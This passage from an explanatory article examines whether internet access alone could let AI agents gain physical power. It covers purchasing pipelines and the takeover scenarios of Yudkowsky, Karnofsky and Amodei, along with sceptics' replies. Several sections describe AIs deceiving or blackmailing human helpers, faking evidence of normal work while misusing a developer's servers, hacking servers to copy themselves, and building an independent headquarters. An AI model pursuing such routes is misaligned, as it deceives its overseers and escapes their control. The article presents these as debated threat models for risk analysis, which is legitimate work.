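# Internet access as a route from AI agents to effects in the physical world

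## How software reaches the physical world through a network

An AI agent that exists only as software can affect the physical world by sending messages, orders or payments over a network to people and businesses that act on them. When an order comes in, warehouse staff pack a box and a courier delivers it, and neither needs to know whether a person or a program placed the order. By late 2026, several companies offered agents that the public could use to shop, make bookings and write to people. People still disagree about how much power such a connection gives a program and how tightly its developers should restrict it.

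### Agents, tools and principals

A digital agent is a program that chooses and takes actions through software towards a goal and has no body of its own. The usual textbook definition of an agent, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is wider. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including robots. This is the first of seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes digital agents, such as coding assistants and trading bots, from physical ones, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots.

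Most recent digital agents run on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Because text alone cannot carry out an action such as a purchase, developers surround the model with software that lists the actions it may take, carries out the ones it selects and feeds back the results. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this software the harness. Each action on the list is a tool. A tool might run a web search, click a button, send an email or call an API, an interface through which one program uses another service without going through a web page made for people.

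*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives a goal in text, writes a plan, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and revises the plan, as many times as the task needs. If one of the tools makes payments, the model can move money by generating a line of text. Zhu and Cai point out that improving a model is separate from giving it more tools, so a weak model with broad credentials can do things that a strong model with no credentials cannot.

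A physical effect is a change outside computers, such as a parcel delivered, a wall painted or a person travelling somewhere. An intermediary is the person, business or machine that turns an agent's message or order into that effect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a related category, the "mediated" environment, in which an agent can influence the outside world only through humans who interpret and act on its output.

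Network access is an agent's ability to exchange data with computers outside its own environment, and it ranges from a short list of approved sites to the whole internet. A sandbox is a closed computing environment built to keep a program's actions from reaching anything outside. Products for the public often combine a sandbox with network access. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, runs on an isolated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A separate process named Sentinel must approve each action before it reaches the internet, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*.

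The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose accounts, money or legal identity it uses. The term comes from the law of agency. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) gives the example of a landlord, the principal, who authorises an estate agent to let a property. An AI agent's user is in roughly the landlord's position, but Krook notes that the developer also sets rules for the agent, which may forbid what the user asks.

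### One purchase, from request to door

*Link Agent Wallet*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, gives "Buy me this book from Stripe Press" as a sample instruction for an agent. Six parties handle an order like this.

The agent first finds the book and gathers the item, quantity, address and payment details that the shop will need. It may also know why its principal wants the book, if the principal mentioned it. The order can fail at this stage if the model refuses the request, a filter on outgoing traffic blocks the shop's site, or the agent gets stuck on the page.

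The agent can then order from a shop by filling in the checkout page as a person would, or by using a commerce protocol, an agreed format in which programs exchange orders. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), based on the fraud-prevention company's data from its own network of merchants, reports that only 20% of agent orders came through protocols in the week of 23 November 2026. This suggests that most agents still use pages designed for people.

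OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* documents one such protocol, for purchases completed inside ChatGPT. By the time an order completes, the shop has the item and quantity, the buyer's name and email address, and a delivery address if there is something to ship. It can also see that the request came from ChatGPT, but the format has no field for the reason behind the purchase. The shop's system can reply that the item is out of stock or that the buyer must sign in, and staff can hold the order for manual review. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, the shop runs its own check of payment and risk signals and then accepts or declines the order. OpenAI has since moved towards checkouts that the shops control, as Josef reported in *OpenAI’s agentic commerce shift* (2026), but the shop decides whether to sell under both arrangements.

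Payment involves a company that knows the buyer much better. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a system in which the agent asks to spend a specific amount at a specific seller. If the customer approves, Stripe's digital wallet, Link, returns a single-use credential, so the agent never handles the real card number. People who sign up to Link must verify their identity with a Social Security number or driver's licence, according to Samler's *What to know about Link*. The bank can still decline the payment or ask the cardholder for further confirmation, a procedure known as 3-D Secure.

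The agent's part ends once the order reaches the warehouse. People or machines pick the book off a shelf, pack it and print a label, working from a title, a name and an address. The shop can still cancel the order until the parcel leaves. OpenAI describes merchants as handling fulfilment and customer support "exactly as they do today", and the route works because nobody had to build a separate delivery system for software.

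The courier usually knows even less, only the sender, the recipient and the weight. A wrong address can stop the parcel, and so can a recipient who never collects it. Someone has to take the book in at the door, and that person would have to agree to do anything further the agent needed done with it. After delivery, the principal can still notice the purchase, because the shop's name appears on their card statement, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*. A principal who never wanted the book can then dispute the charge, though the book will already have arrived.

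Parties further along this chain know less about the order. The principal and the agent may know the purpose, the payment company knows the payer, the shop knows the goods, and the courier knows little beyond the address. This does not matter for a book, but when goods are dangerous only in combination, or only in certain hands, each business may see an ordinary order.

Purchases like this were growing fast in late 2026 from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Stripe's Link handled about $20 million of agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to New York Times figures that Landymore cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe processed $40 billion over the same period a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly one dollar in 2,000.

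### The routes from a message to an effect

Ordering goods is the route the book took. Small businesses use it too. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* lists whiteboard markers among the things that Claude Duet, an assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, can buy once the owner approves. Some agents run the shop themselves, choosing and reordering the stock.

Contracting a service means paying a business to do something at a given time and place. *Agentic Web* (2025) mentions the ChatGPT agent of July 2025, which could book reservations for its user. If the reservation is at a restaurant, the staff hold a table and a cook makes dinner. The business decides who does the work and how, and it can turn the customer away.

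Hiring workers removes that layer, because the agent picks the person and writes the instructions. RentAHuman, a marketplace for this purpose, opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes its API for agents and its escrow system, which holds payments before workers receive them. One advertisement that Krook reproduces asked for someone to meet a man named David at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. The advertisement shows that an agent can post such an errand, but not that anyone carried it out, and Krook says some users post as a joke.

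An agent can cause physical effects by messaging people, which requires neither money nor a contract. For example, it can email one of its user's colleagues and ask them to carry the projector to room four. Muse can send emails on its user's behalf, although it asks for approval first. This is the cheapest of the four routes but probably the hardest to predict, because the recipient may ignore the message, query it or do as it asks.

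A fifth route is direct control of connected machines, with no person or business in between. The agent sends a command, and a lock, a laboratory instrument or a robot arm carries it out. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed a Model Hardware Standard, a common software layer through which agents can find and operate programmable laboratory and manufacturing equipment. Zhu and Cai caution that a shared interface does not give a model any understanding of fluids or collisions, and that the public demonstrations came from Anthropic and its partner laboratories. This route requires that somebody has already connected a suitable machine, whereas the other four need only people and businesses that answer messages.

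### Three separate questions

Arguments about agents and physical power often slide between three questions that have different answers.

An AI agent can cause some physical effects, such as the delivery of a book. Disagreement that seems to be about whether it can is nearly always about one of the other two questions.

The book does not establish whether an agent can cause a large or harmful effect. Large effects usually take many steps, and Zhu and Cai show that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on one attempt and its errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p* to the power *k*. At 90% per step, twenty steps in a row succeed about 12% of the time. The formula underestimates the success of an agent that notices a failure and tries again, and it does not hold when errors share a cause, so it is more useful as a warning against extrapolating from one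 success than as a forecast. A small effect could also be harmful, such as a single order of the wrong thing to the wrong address.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining its degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in. An agent with intermediate control that must work through people scores 3, the same as an agent with slight control that can move objects itself. At every level of control above mere observation, having to work through people lowers the score by one point. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the scores are heuristics, and nobody has measured how much depending on people reduces an agent's power. Much of the debate is about whether the reduction is as large as the scores imply or close to zero.

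An agent that gets help from its principal once may later be able to act without the principal's help or knowledge. In the book purchase, the principal supplied the verified identity and the money, and clicked to approve. According to Krook, a user must also hand over card details or a login before an agent can hire anyone. However, Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announces plans to let people set spending limits and choose when agents may act without further approval. Selected users in the United States can already deposit money in advance for the AI shopping service Instinct to spend, according to BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins*. The principal may then learn of a purchase only afterwards. Krook's first scenario, which is hypothetical, starts from this kind of delegation. A user sets a lawful objective, and the agent commits a crime in pursuing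 it. An agent with no principal would have a harder time, because it would have to find money and a usable identity by itself.

An agent that can do serious harm only with its principal's full cooperation is a tool for people who already intend harm, and checks on customers are the natural defence. An agent that acts unasked but only on a small scale is a nuisance, for example by sending unwanted parcels. The most alarming claims hold only if an agent can both act unasked and do serious harm.

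### Four views

According to the sufficiency argument, a capable enough agent needs only internet access to gain physical power. It could obtain money online, then get people to do tasks that require a body by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

Sceptics argue that the physical world limits an online agent however clever it is, because goods take time to make and move, workers misread instructions, and sellers want to know who is buying. They think better reasoning would not remove most of the obstacles between getting one parcel delivered and building a factory or a weapon.

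Others regard network access as the most important boundary to place around an agent. Ordering, contracting, hiring and messaging all begin with data leaving the agent's environment, so a developer who controls outgoing data can block all four.

Critics consider internet access too crude a boundary to rely on, because access comes in many degrees and one approved site where an agent can hire people may give it more physical reach than a thousand sites that only publish text. They would look instead at what an agent can do with its connection, including the money it can spend, the passwords it holds and the people who will act on its messages.

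## The view that internet access is enough for physical power

People who argue that internet access is enough often begin by comparing an AI agent to a remote worker. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do this in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. On a page headed *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, they write that being on a computer with an internet connection "isn't much of a limitation". They argue that an AI with internet access could do anything a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. If it needed physical work done, it could pay, blackmail or trick people, or simply ask them.

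They also mention crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, which shows that a person can direct physical work without being present. However, crime bosses had subordinates, savings and a reputation for violence before they went to prison, and a remote worker has a bank account and a legal name. An agent acting without its principal's help would have to acquire the equivalents online. The sufficiency argument is an account of how it could do that and then acquire its own equipment.

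### The four steps

The argument's supporters tell different stories, but each story depends on the same four claims.

1. Physical work is for sale to remote customers. Businesses and individuals will make, move or assemble things for someone they know only through messages and payments.
2. The agent can obtain money. It might earn it, steal it or persuade someone else to spend theirs.
3. Nobody along the way recognises and stops the order. Every seller, bank, courier and helper whose cooperation the agent needs either fails to see the purpose or goes along with it.
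4. The results add up to lasting power that no longer depends on human cooperation. The agent ends up with equipment that it can run, repair and defend even if people stop working for it.

Step 1 is the least controversial because it describes an economy that already exists. The remaining dispute is over how far that economy extends, since a stranger can buy a book much more easily than a laboratory procedure.

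Step 2 may matter less than it seems to, because an agent that can persuade people needs less money. Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples of language models already influencing people. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chat model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back. Another language model's output led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Neither model was trying to influence anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a capable AI could do if it tried. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the users only complained to a company and the crowd only went to watch a parade, whereas building something requires people to follow a series of instructions correctly, often over weeks.

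Step 3 covers everyone involved, but sellers and couriers rarely learn what an order is for, as with the book from Stripe Press, so an agent may not need to deceive most of them.

Step 4 concerns the difference between purchasing and power. A company that buys everything it needs can still collapse if its suppliers stop selling to it, and an agent that works entirely through paid helpers has the same weakness. Someone who accepts the first three steps but rejects the fourth would expect online agents to cause a good deal of trouble, perhaps serious harm, without gaining lasting control over anything.

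All four steps have to hold, and multiplying four modest probabilities gives a very small number. Yudkowsky (2008) gave the usual reply to this objection in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He compared the agent to a hacker who combines several weak flaws in a computer system to gain full control of it. If one path is blocked, the agent takes another.

An invented example shows how much alternative routes matter. Suppose an agent has only one route through each of four steps, and each route works one time in five. It completes all four steps with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. With ten independent routes through each step, each with the same chance of working, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the agent completes all four steps about 63% of the time.

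The second calculation fails if a single obstacle blocks many routes, such as an identity check that every payment company applies. It also fails if the first unsuccessful attempt alerts people who then shut the agent down. Much of the disagreement between supporters and sceptics is about whether an agent could fail unnoticed and try again.

All four steps concern what an agent could do, so a separate argument is needed for why it would want physical power. The best-known is the "instrumental convergence" thesis in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It holds that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different aims are likely to share them. Bostrom qualifies the claim about resources, noting that acquiring more may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology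 to gather them easily or that competes with others of similar power.

### If the agent is superintelligent

The older version of the argument assumes a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. In its most famous illustration, from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, an AI first learns to design proteins that work together as a very simple molecular machine. It emails orders to commercial laboratories that make genetic material and proteins and ship them by courier. It also finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into combining the deliveries. The resulting machine builds better machines, which build better ones, until the AI has equipment that can copy itself and manufacture almost anything.

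Yudkowsky guessed that all this might take about a week once the AI had solved the protein problem. He called the end point "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to change the physical world quickly and on a large scale. He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, for which a week of waiting for couriers would amount to more than 19,000 years of thought. Human helpers, however willing, would be so slow that the AI would have a strong reason to replace them with its own machines, which would let events move at its pace.

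The first three steps of the scenario require only one set of orders, one helper and enough money to pay for both. The AI does not have to run a company or recruit a movement, so the difficulty of building a factory through hired strangers does not refute the scenario. But nearly all the difficulty then lies in designing the first machine, which must work when an untrained or uninformed person assembles it.

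Yudkowsky presented this as only what he could think of, not as a forecast, and wrote that a much more intelligent system would presumably find something better. He also called absolute power a conservative engineering assumption. He meant that developers should design an AI that would not harm people even if it could do anything, just as engineers design bridges for heavier loads than they will probably carry. A reader can accept this design rule and still doubt that mail-order proteins would ever lead to self-copying machines.

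Fourteen years later, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky stated the claim in general terms. He wrote that a sufficiently capable system with a moderate-capacity channel for influencing the world will easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He repeated the synthesis scenario with small changes and called it his "lower-bound model". He expects a superintelligence to have better options than the one he described, so an objection to one detail of the scenario does not refute his general claim.

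The claim that internet access is enough for physical power is hard to test because it does not depend on any particular route. Evidence against one route does little to weaken it, and the general claim needs other support. Yudkowsky offers a historical example. He says critics used to object that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a protein folds, and that he has heard this less since AlphaFold 2, an AI system, made great progress on the problem in 2020. The critics were too confident about that obstacle. But designing a set of new proteins that assemble into a working machine is a larger task than predicting the shape of an existing one, so the example removes one objection and leaves most of the scenario unproven.

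Further down the same list, Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape control even if it could only produce text that people read. On this view, internet access is enough for physical power but not necessary, because the AI could act through its readers. A developer who took the claim literally would get little reassurance from disconnecting such a system from the network while continuing to talk to it.

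Bostrom's account relies less on any single technology. In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, he discusses "cognitive superpowers", skills in which an AI vastly outperforms people. An online reading group's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, cover six of them, including making money, hacking and manipulating people. Bostrom then describes how an AI with such skills could prepare in secret. It could affect the physical world by taking over robots and automated laboratories, persuading people to carry out physical tasks for it, or paying for services with money made online. Because these routes are separate, the AI could lack one of the skills and still succeed.

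Yudkowsky and Soares use the synthesis scenario as part of a larger argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies cannot reliably choose the goals of an AI trained with current methods, that a superintelligence would end up with goals incompatible with human survival, and that people would lose the conflict that followed. They conclude that nobody should build one. Internet access is relevant mainly to their explanation of why people would lose. In the supplement they say that a superintelligence might not need robots, and that "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab" could be enough.

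Another page of the supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, explains why they think the technology is possible. Living things already contain the kind of machine the scenario requires. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and a population of them can double in less than a day. Every cell contains ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and assemble the proteins those instructions describe. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider it established that tiny, general-purpose, self-copying factories exist in nature, but it is uncertain whether an engineer could control and improve on them.

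Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do better than nature because evolution is a poor designer. It changes one small thing at a time, each change has to be useful by itself, and it cannot start again. For example, the nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, around a large artery near the heart and back up again, a path of about fifteen feet. A human engineer would have taken the short route. Proteins also hold their shape through forces much weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron, so Yudkowsky and Soares think that designers could eventually use far stronger materials.

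The best historical example for this view is a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and estimated that the contents of all the world's books would fit into a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew that 100 atoms was a cautious figure, because DNA stores a bit in about fifty. The storage element in a modern two-terabyte memory card is nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds about one fifty-seventh as much. He was roughly right about what physics allows, well before an industry was working towards it. But the industry took more than sixty years to get this close, and it needed enormous factories.

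The example is therefore much stronger evidence that such technology is possible than that it could arrive quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares base their claim about speed on their estimate that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. They accept that it would have to run some physical experiments but think that these would not delay it much. Critics disagree, and *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the necessary trial and error would take decades.

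Step 4 depends almost entirely on the assumption of superintelligence, since only an inventor far beyond human ability could turn one small delivery into independence from every human supplier. The assumption also makes step 3 more plausible. The helper in *AGI Ruin* has no idea that the customer is an AI, and a sufficiently skilled designer might split or disguise the work so that nobody understands it. Step 2 hardly matters, because the sums are small. The assumption does not support step 1. However intelligent the agent is, a laboratory has to exist and accept the order, so screening by suppliers could matter even if the agent is superintelligent.

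### If the agents are ordinary but numerous

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks internet access would be enough for AIs to gain physical power even if they weren't superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines an AI that can do roughly what a skilled person can do when working remotely from a computer, and argues that the danger comes from the number of copies.

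Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using rough figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that a human-level system would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, which is a little over 300 million years, or run more than 300 million copies for one year each.

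Karnofsky estimates that this many copies would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the United States armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Their number could then grow, because the copies could earn money to rent computers for more copies, and some could research how to run the system more cheaply.

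The figure depends only on the ratio between the computing power used to train the system and the computing power needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much as Karnofsky assumed, with nothing else changed, the developer could run about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the American forces. He assumed that the system would arrive fairly soon, around 2036, and says that the report's central estimates would give more copies. The argument does not depend on a precise figure, but it does depend on the copies being as good as skilled people at long, complicated work, because a hundred million unreliable assistants would not amount to a rival civilisation.

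Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation on Earth and can act only through the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a similar number of AIs without bodies.

The comparison is useful because it makes machine intelligence less mysterious, since everyone knows that skilled people can earn money, make friends and organise projects online. It also assumes, less obviously, that the whole population shares one aim, which real populations of that size do not. Karnofsky is open about this and asks readers to suppose that humans keep building AIs that coordinate with each other against people. He leaves the reasons why they might do so to later essays.

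The comparison also differs from the real situation because people could not switch off another planet but could switch off the AIs' servers, which stand in buildings that people own. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would try to obtain an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and eventually factories without interference. They would recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them well later. The AIs would then give these allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property. Humans would own everything on paper, so the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong.

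Some of this would not require an ally. Karnofsky notes that a customer can rent computing time without appearing in person, and that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The AIs might also stay on the computers of the company running them. If they found security flaws in its systems, they could fake evidence that they were doing their normal work while using the computers for their own purposes.

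He describes two situations in which this could happen. In the first, people have put AIs to work throughout the economy, and some of the AIs operate vehicles, robots or weapons. They behave well most of the time and wait for a moment when acting together could succeed, as people under a government they hate may wait years before a revolution. In this scenario people have already given the AIs a great deal of physical equipment, so it is not really a case of internet access being enough.

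In Karnofsky's second situation, people have been cautious and have created only a few human-level AIs. One of them breaks into enough servers to copy itself a few times, recruits a handful of allies and starts to make money. To an outsider, the operation looks like a group of people renting computers for financial trading. Karnofsky describes this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone with enough computing power could turn one AI into a great many. The AI would need only a network connection and some security flaws, which Karnofsky considers common.

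The large number of copies matters most in step 2. Millions of skilled copies working without salaries could plausibly earn a lot of money, although they would compete with each other and drive down the price of whatever they sold. The human allies Karnofsky describes make step 3 possible, because a seller who checks the customer's identity finds a real person. The allies also take care of step 1, since they can buy land or sign a building contract like any other customer.

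Step 4 is harder to accept in this version because the AIs have no miraculous technology, so they need factories, power stations and spare parts. Karnofsky suggests that a headquarters could grow until people hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. This is a weaker kind of independence than Yudkowsky's, since a small country may be able to defend itself and still rely on trade. The headquarters might protect the AIs long enough for them to build the rest of what they need, but Karnofsky calls this part of the essay "necessarily speculative" and does not estimate how long it would take or how many people would have to help.

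### Ordering materials as part of the definition

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, repeats his definition of powerful AI from an earlier essay. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use every interface available to a person working virtually, including the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments, and give directions to people or take them, all more skilfully than the most capable humans. It has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

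The definition combines both versions' assumptions. Amodei's system is much more intelligent than any individual, and its developer can run millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such people suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. He believes the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over if it chose to.

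Someone who accepts that AI of this kind is coming has already accepted that it will be able to place orders and manage people competently. That covers the agent's side of step 1 and much of step 2, but sellers might still refuse some orders. Amodei also allows that the system might have to wait for the physical world to respond.

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he rejects the idea that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He says that people who reason this way mistake a general argument about incentives for proof. He still considers the danger real, because developers have already seen strange and deceptive behaviour in their models and cannot reliably predict it.

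Amodei considers the lack of a body the best counterargument to his claim that such a country could take over. He replies that the AIs could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up research on robots or build their own. He then questions whether they would need a physical presence at all, since people already do a lot for others they have never met. Most employees of large companies do this, but they also expect to be paid next month and can go to court if they aren't. An AI that had openly turned against people would find it much harder to offer either assurance. Amodei's observation therefore supports step 1 more strongly than step 4, unless the AI could hide its purpose from its workers or had its robots ready before they found out.

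## The view that the physical world limits what online agents can do

Sceptics of the sufficiency argument usually accept that an AI agent can order a book, pay a contractor or persuade someone to run an errand, but they doubt that a long series of such actions would ever add up to power. Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, notes that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. People who worry about superintelligence usually mean something more like skill at reasoning, and they still have to show that this skill leads to power.

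Katja Grace (2022), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that how much a person can do mostly does not depend on individual intelligence. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of knowledge that other people built up and because banks and communications let strangers cooperate. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than any person would add to technology roughly as much as an outstanding scientist, and far less than a whole society.

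She accepts that a group of AIs more capable than a large number of people could still make great progress. Her comparison is therefore a much stronger argument against the power of a single agent than against that of the hundreds of millions of copies Karnofsky imagines. Other objections concern obstacles that more copies alone would not remove.

### Experiments take time

In step 4 of the sufficiency argument, an agent's purchases give it equipment that no longer needs people. Nobody has built such equipment, so the agent would have to invent it, and sceptics say that invention requires experiments that thought cannot replace. An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already measured how its chips behave, but a designer of self-copying molecular machines has no such catalogue of parts. Somebody with a good laboratory has to make the parts,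 watch them fail and report exactly how, which is much more than the uninformed helper with a beaker does in Yudkowsky's scenario.

*Contra EY* uses past projects to estimate that it would take at least 30 years before an AI could do without people. Some projects went very fast. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but both companies relied on decades of earlier work. The estimate is based on slower cases, such as the aeroplane and mRNA vaccines. The Wright brothers, who had little to build on, took four years to produce a successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Scientists first synthesised mRNA, the molecule in Moderna's vaccine, 36 years before anyone mass-produced a vaccine from it.

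The slow cases are a poor guide to how long the physical work takes, because they include years when few people were trying. Submarines took 63 years to go from a working demonstration in 1800 to sinking a warship, and one reader of the essay objected that there had been little pressure to develop them faster. The 30-year figure includes time spent waiting for money and interest as well as for experiments, so it is at best a rough guess.

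The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued against AI takeover stories since at least 2014, when Electronic Design summarised his case in *Robots will not achieve world domination*. In a discussion with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he gives the example of a new rocket. A million AIs that think 100 times as fast as people could finish the design much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test the rocket, and the AIs could do little to speed that up.

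Supporters of the sufficiency argument reply that simulation can replace most of the tests. Chemists already have approximate methods that predict the behaviour of molecules fairly well with a small fraction of the computation a full quantum calculation needs. A designer needs such methods only for the basic parts, just as engineers can lay out a circuit from a simple description of each component, without simulating the electrons in every transistor. Yudkowsky adds that a designer can choose unusual proteins that fold in especially predictable ways and ignore the difficult ones.

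Lee answers that every simulation leaves something out, and only a physical test can show whether the missing part mattered. A supplier might also send a component that does not match its specification, making the real rocket differ from the simulated one. A reader countered that engineers get each new skyscraper design right the first time, without building a series of towers that collapse until one stays up.

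Engineers can build a skyscraper without a trial run because they have enough data about its parts. That data came from long experience with steel and concrete, and no comparable record exists for machines of a kind nobody has made. The example is therefore a good reply to the claim that AIs could never skip tests, but it does little to refute the claim that they would need many tests for something wholly new.

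Some of the technical objections have also become dated. In 2022 *Contra EY* pointed out that AlphaFold could not predict how several proteins fit together or how they bind to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts many of these interactions.

### What instant thinking would save

Even if an agent cannot avoid experiments, it might need only a few or run many at once. The project below is invented, and so are its numbers, but it shows which of these changes matters most. It rests on four assumptions:

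- The project has *N* = 40 physical steps, such as making a part and testing it. Each step can start only after the one before it has worked.
- Each attempt at a step takes *d* = 10 days for ordering, delivery, assembly and measurement.
- Each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5. A failure costs only the time it took, and the team tries again.
- A human team spends *t* = 10 days thinking before each attempt.

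A step that succeeds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected length of the project is *N* × (*d* + *t*) ÷ *p*. For the human team, that is 40 × 20 ÷ 0.5 = 1,600 days, or about 4.4 years. If thinking becomes instant, *t* falls to zero and the project takes 800 days, so faster thinking alone can at most halve the time.

Beyond a certain point, thinking faster barely shortens the project. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as the team, the minimum speed Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, would think for less than a minute and a half before each attempt. One that thinks a million times as fast as the team would think for less than a second, and would finish the project about two hours earlier.

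| Version of the project | Expected time |
|---|---|
| Human team | 1,600 days |
| Instant thinking | 800 days |
| Instant thinking, and 90% of attempts succeed | 444 days |
| Instant thinking, and helpers make five different versions at once | 413 days |
| Instant thinking, and every attempt succeeds | 400 days |
| Instant thinking, five versions at once, and the work splits into four independent chains of ten steps | about 109 days |

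A more intelligent agent would probably also make better guesses, which would raise *p*. Making several versions at once has a similar effect, because the project moves on as soon as one of them works. With five versions, at least one works 97% of the time, provided they do not all share the same flaw. But neither change can bring a chain of 40 ten-day steps below 400 days, because each step has to wait for the result of the one before. To finish sooner, the agent has to find parts of the project that do not depend on each other, as in the last row.

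The other way to finish sooner is to take fewer steps, which a good simulation allows, or to shorten each step, which usually requires better equipment. Some steps are long even in mature industries. According to a comment reproduced in *Contra EY*, turning raw materials into finished computer chips takes about 14 to 24 weeks, even for a company that already has the machines. Five generations of chip, each designed after tests of the previous one, would take 70 to 120 weeks if nothing went wrong.

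Yudkowsky's guess of about a week makes sense if building the first molecular machine takes a few quick steps that nearly always work. The guess of 30 years requires far more steps, or much longer ones. Nobody knows how many steps it would take or how often they would fail, so the arithmetic cannot settle the dispute, but it shows that appeals to an AI's speed of thought cannot settle it either.

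### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people use without being able to put it fully into words, such as a technician's sense that a machine sounds wrong. This is a problem for step 1, the claim that an agent can buy the physical work it needs, because an agent that works by email can pass on only what it can describe. Lee argues that important information is also scattered in small pieces through companies and industries, so there is no single database for an AI to read. Grace adds that a factory's owner benefits every day from the thinking its builders put into it without necessarily being able to explain that thinking, and someone reading about the factory online learns even less.

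An agent could respond by hiring people who already have the skills, just as a customer can commission a violin without knowing how to carve one. Lee accepts that an AI could get people to help, but he does not expect it to be much faster at this than a human. He also thinks that if a stranger started asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, the company would eventually notice and tell them to stop answering. One reader doubted this, because phishing emails regularly fool large organisations.

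Hiring people works well as a way around an agent's lack of practical skill when someone already sells that skill and the agent can judge the work. It works less well when the agent relies on workers to report what went wrong, because they can't report problems they can't describe. If a technology does not exist yet, nobody has the practical skill for it. The agent's helpers would have to develop that skill through trial and error, so the agent would still have to wait for experiments.

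Grace, though sceptical, guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on humanity's shared knowledge, and that they could learn by taking part in society if people let them. An agent that spends years working with engineers might therefore learn a good deal of what they know. This would help a trusted assistant much more than an agent working in secret.

### Power, repairs and spare parts

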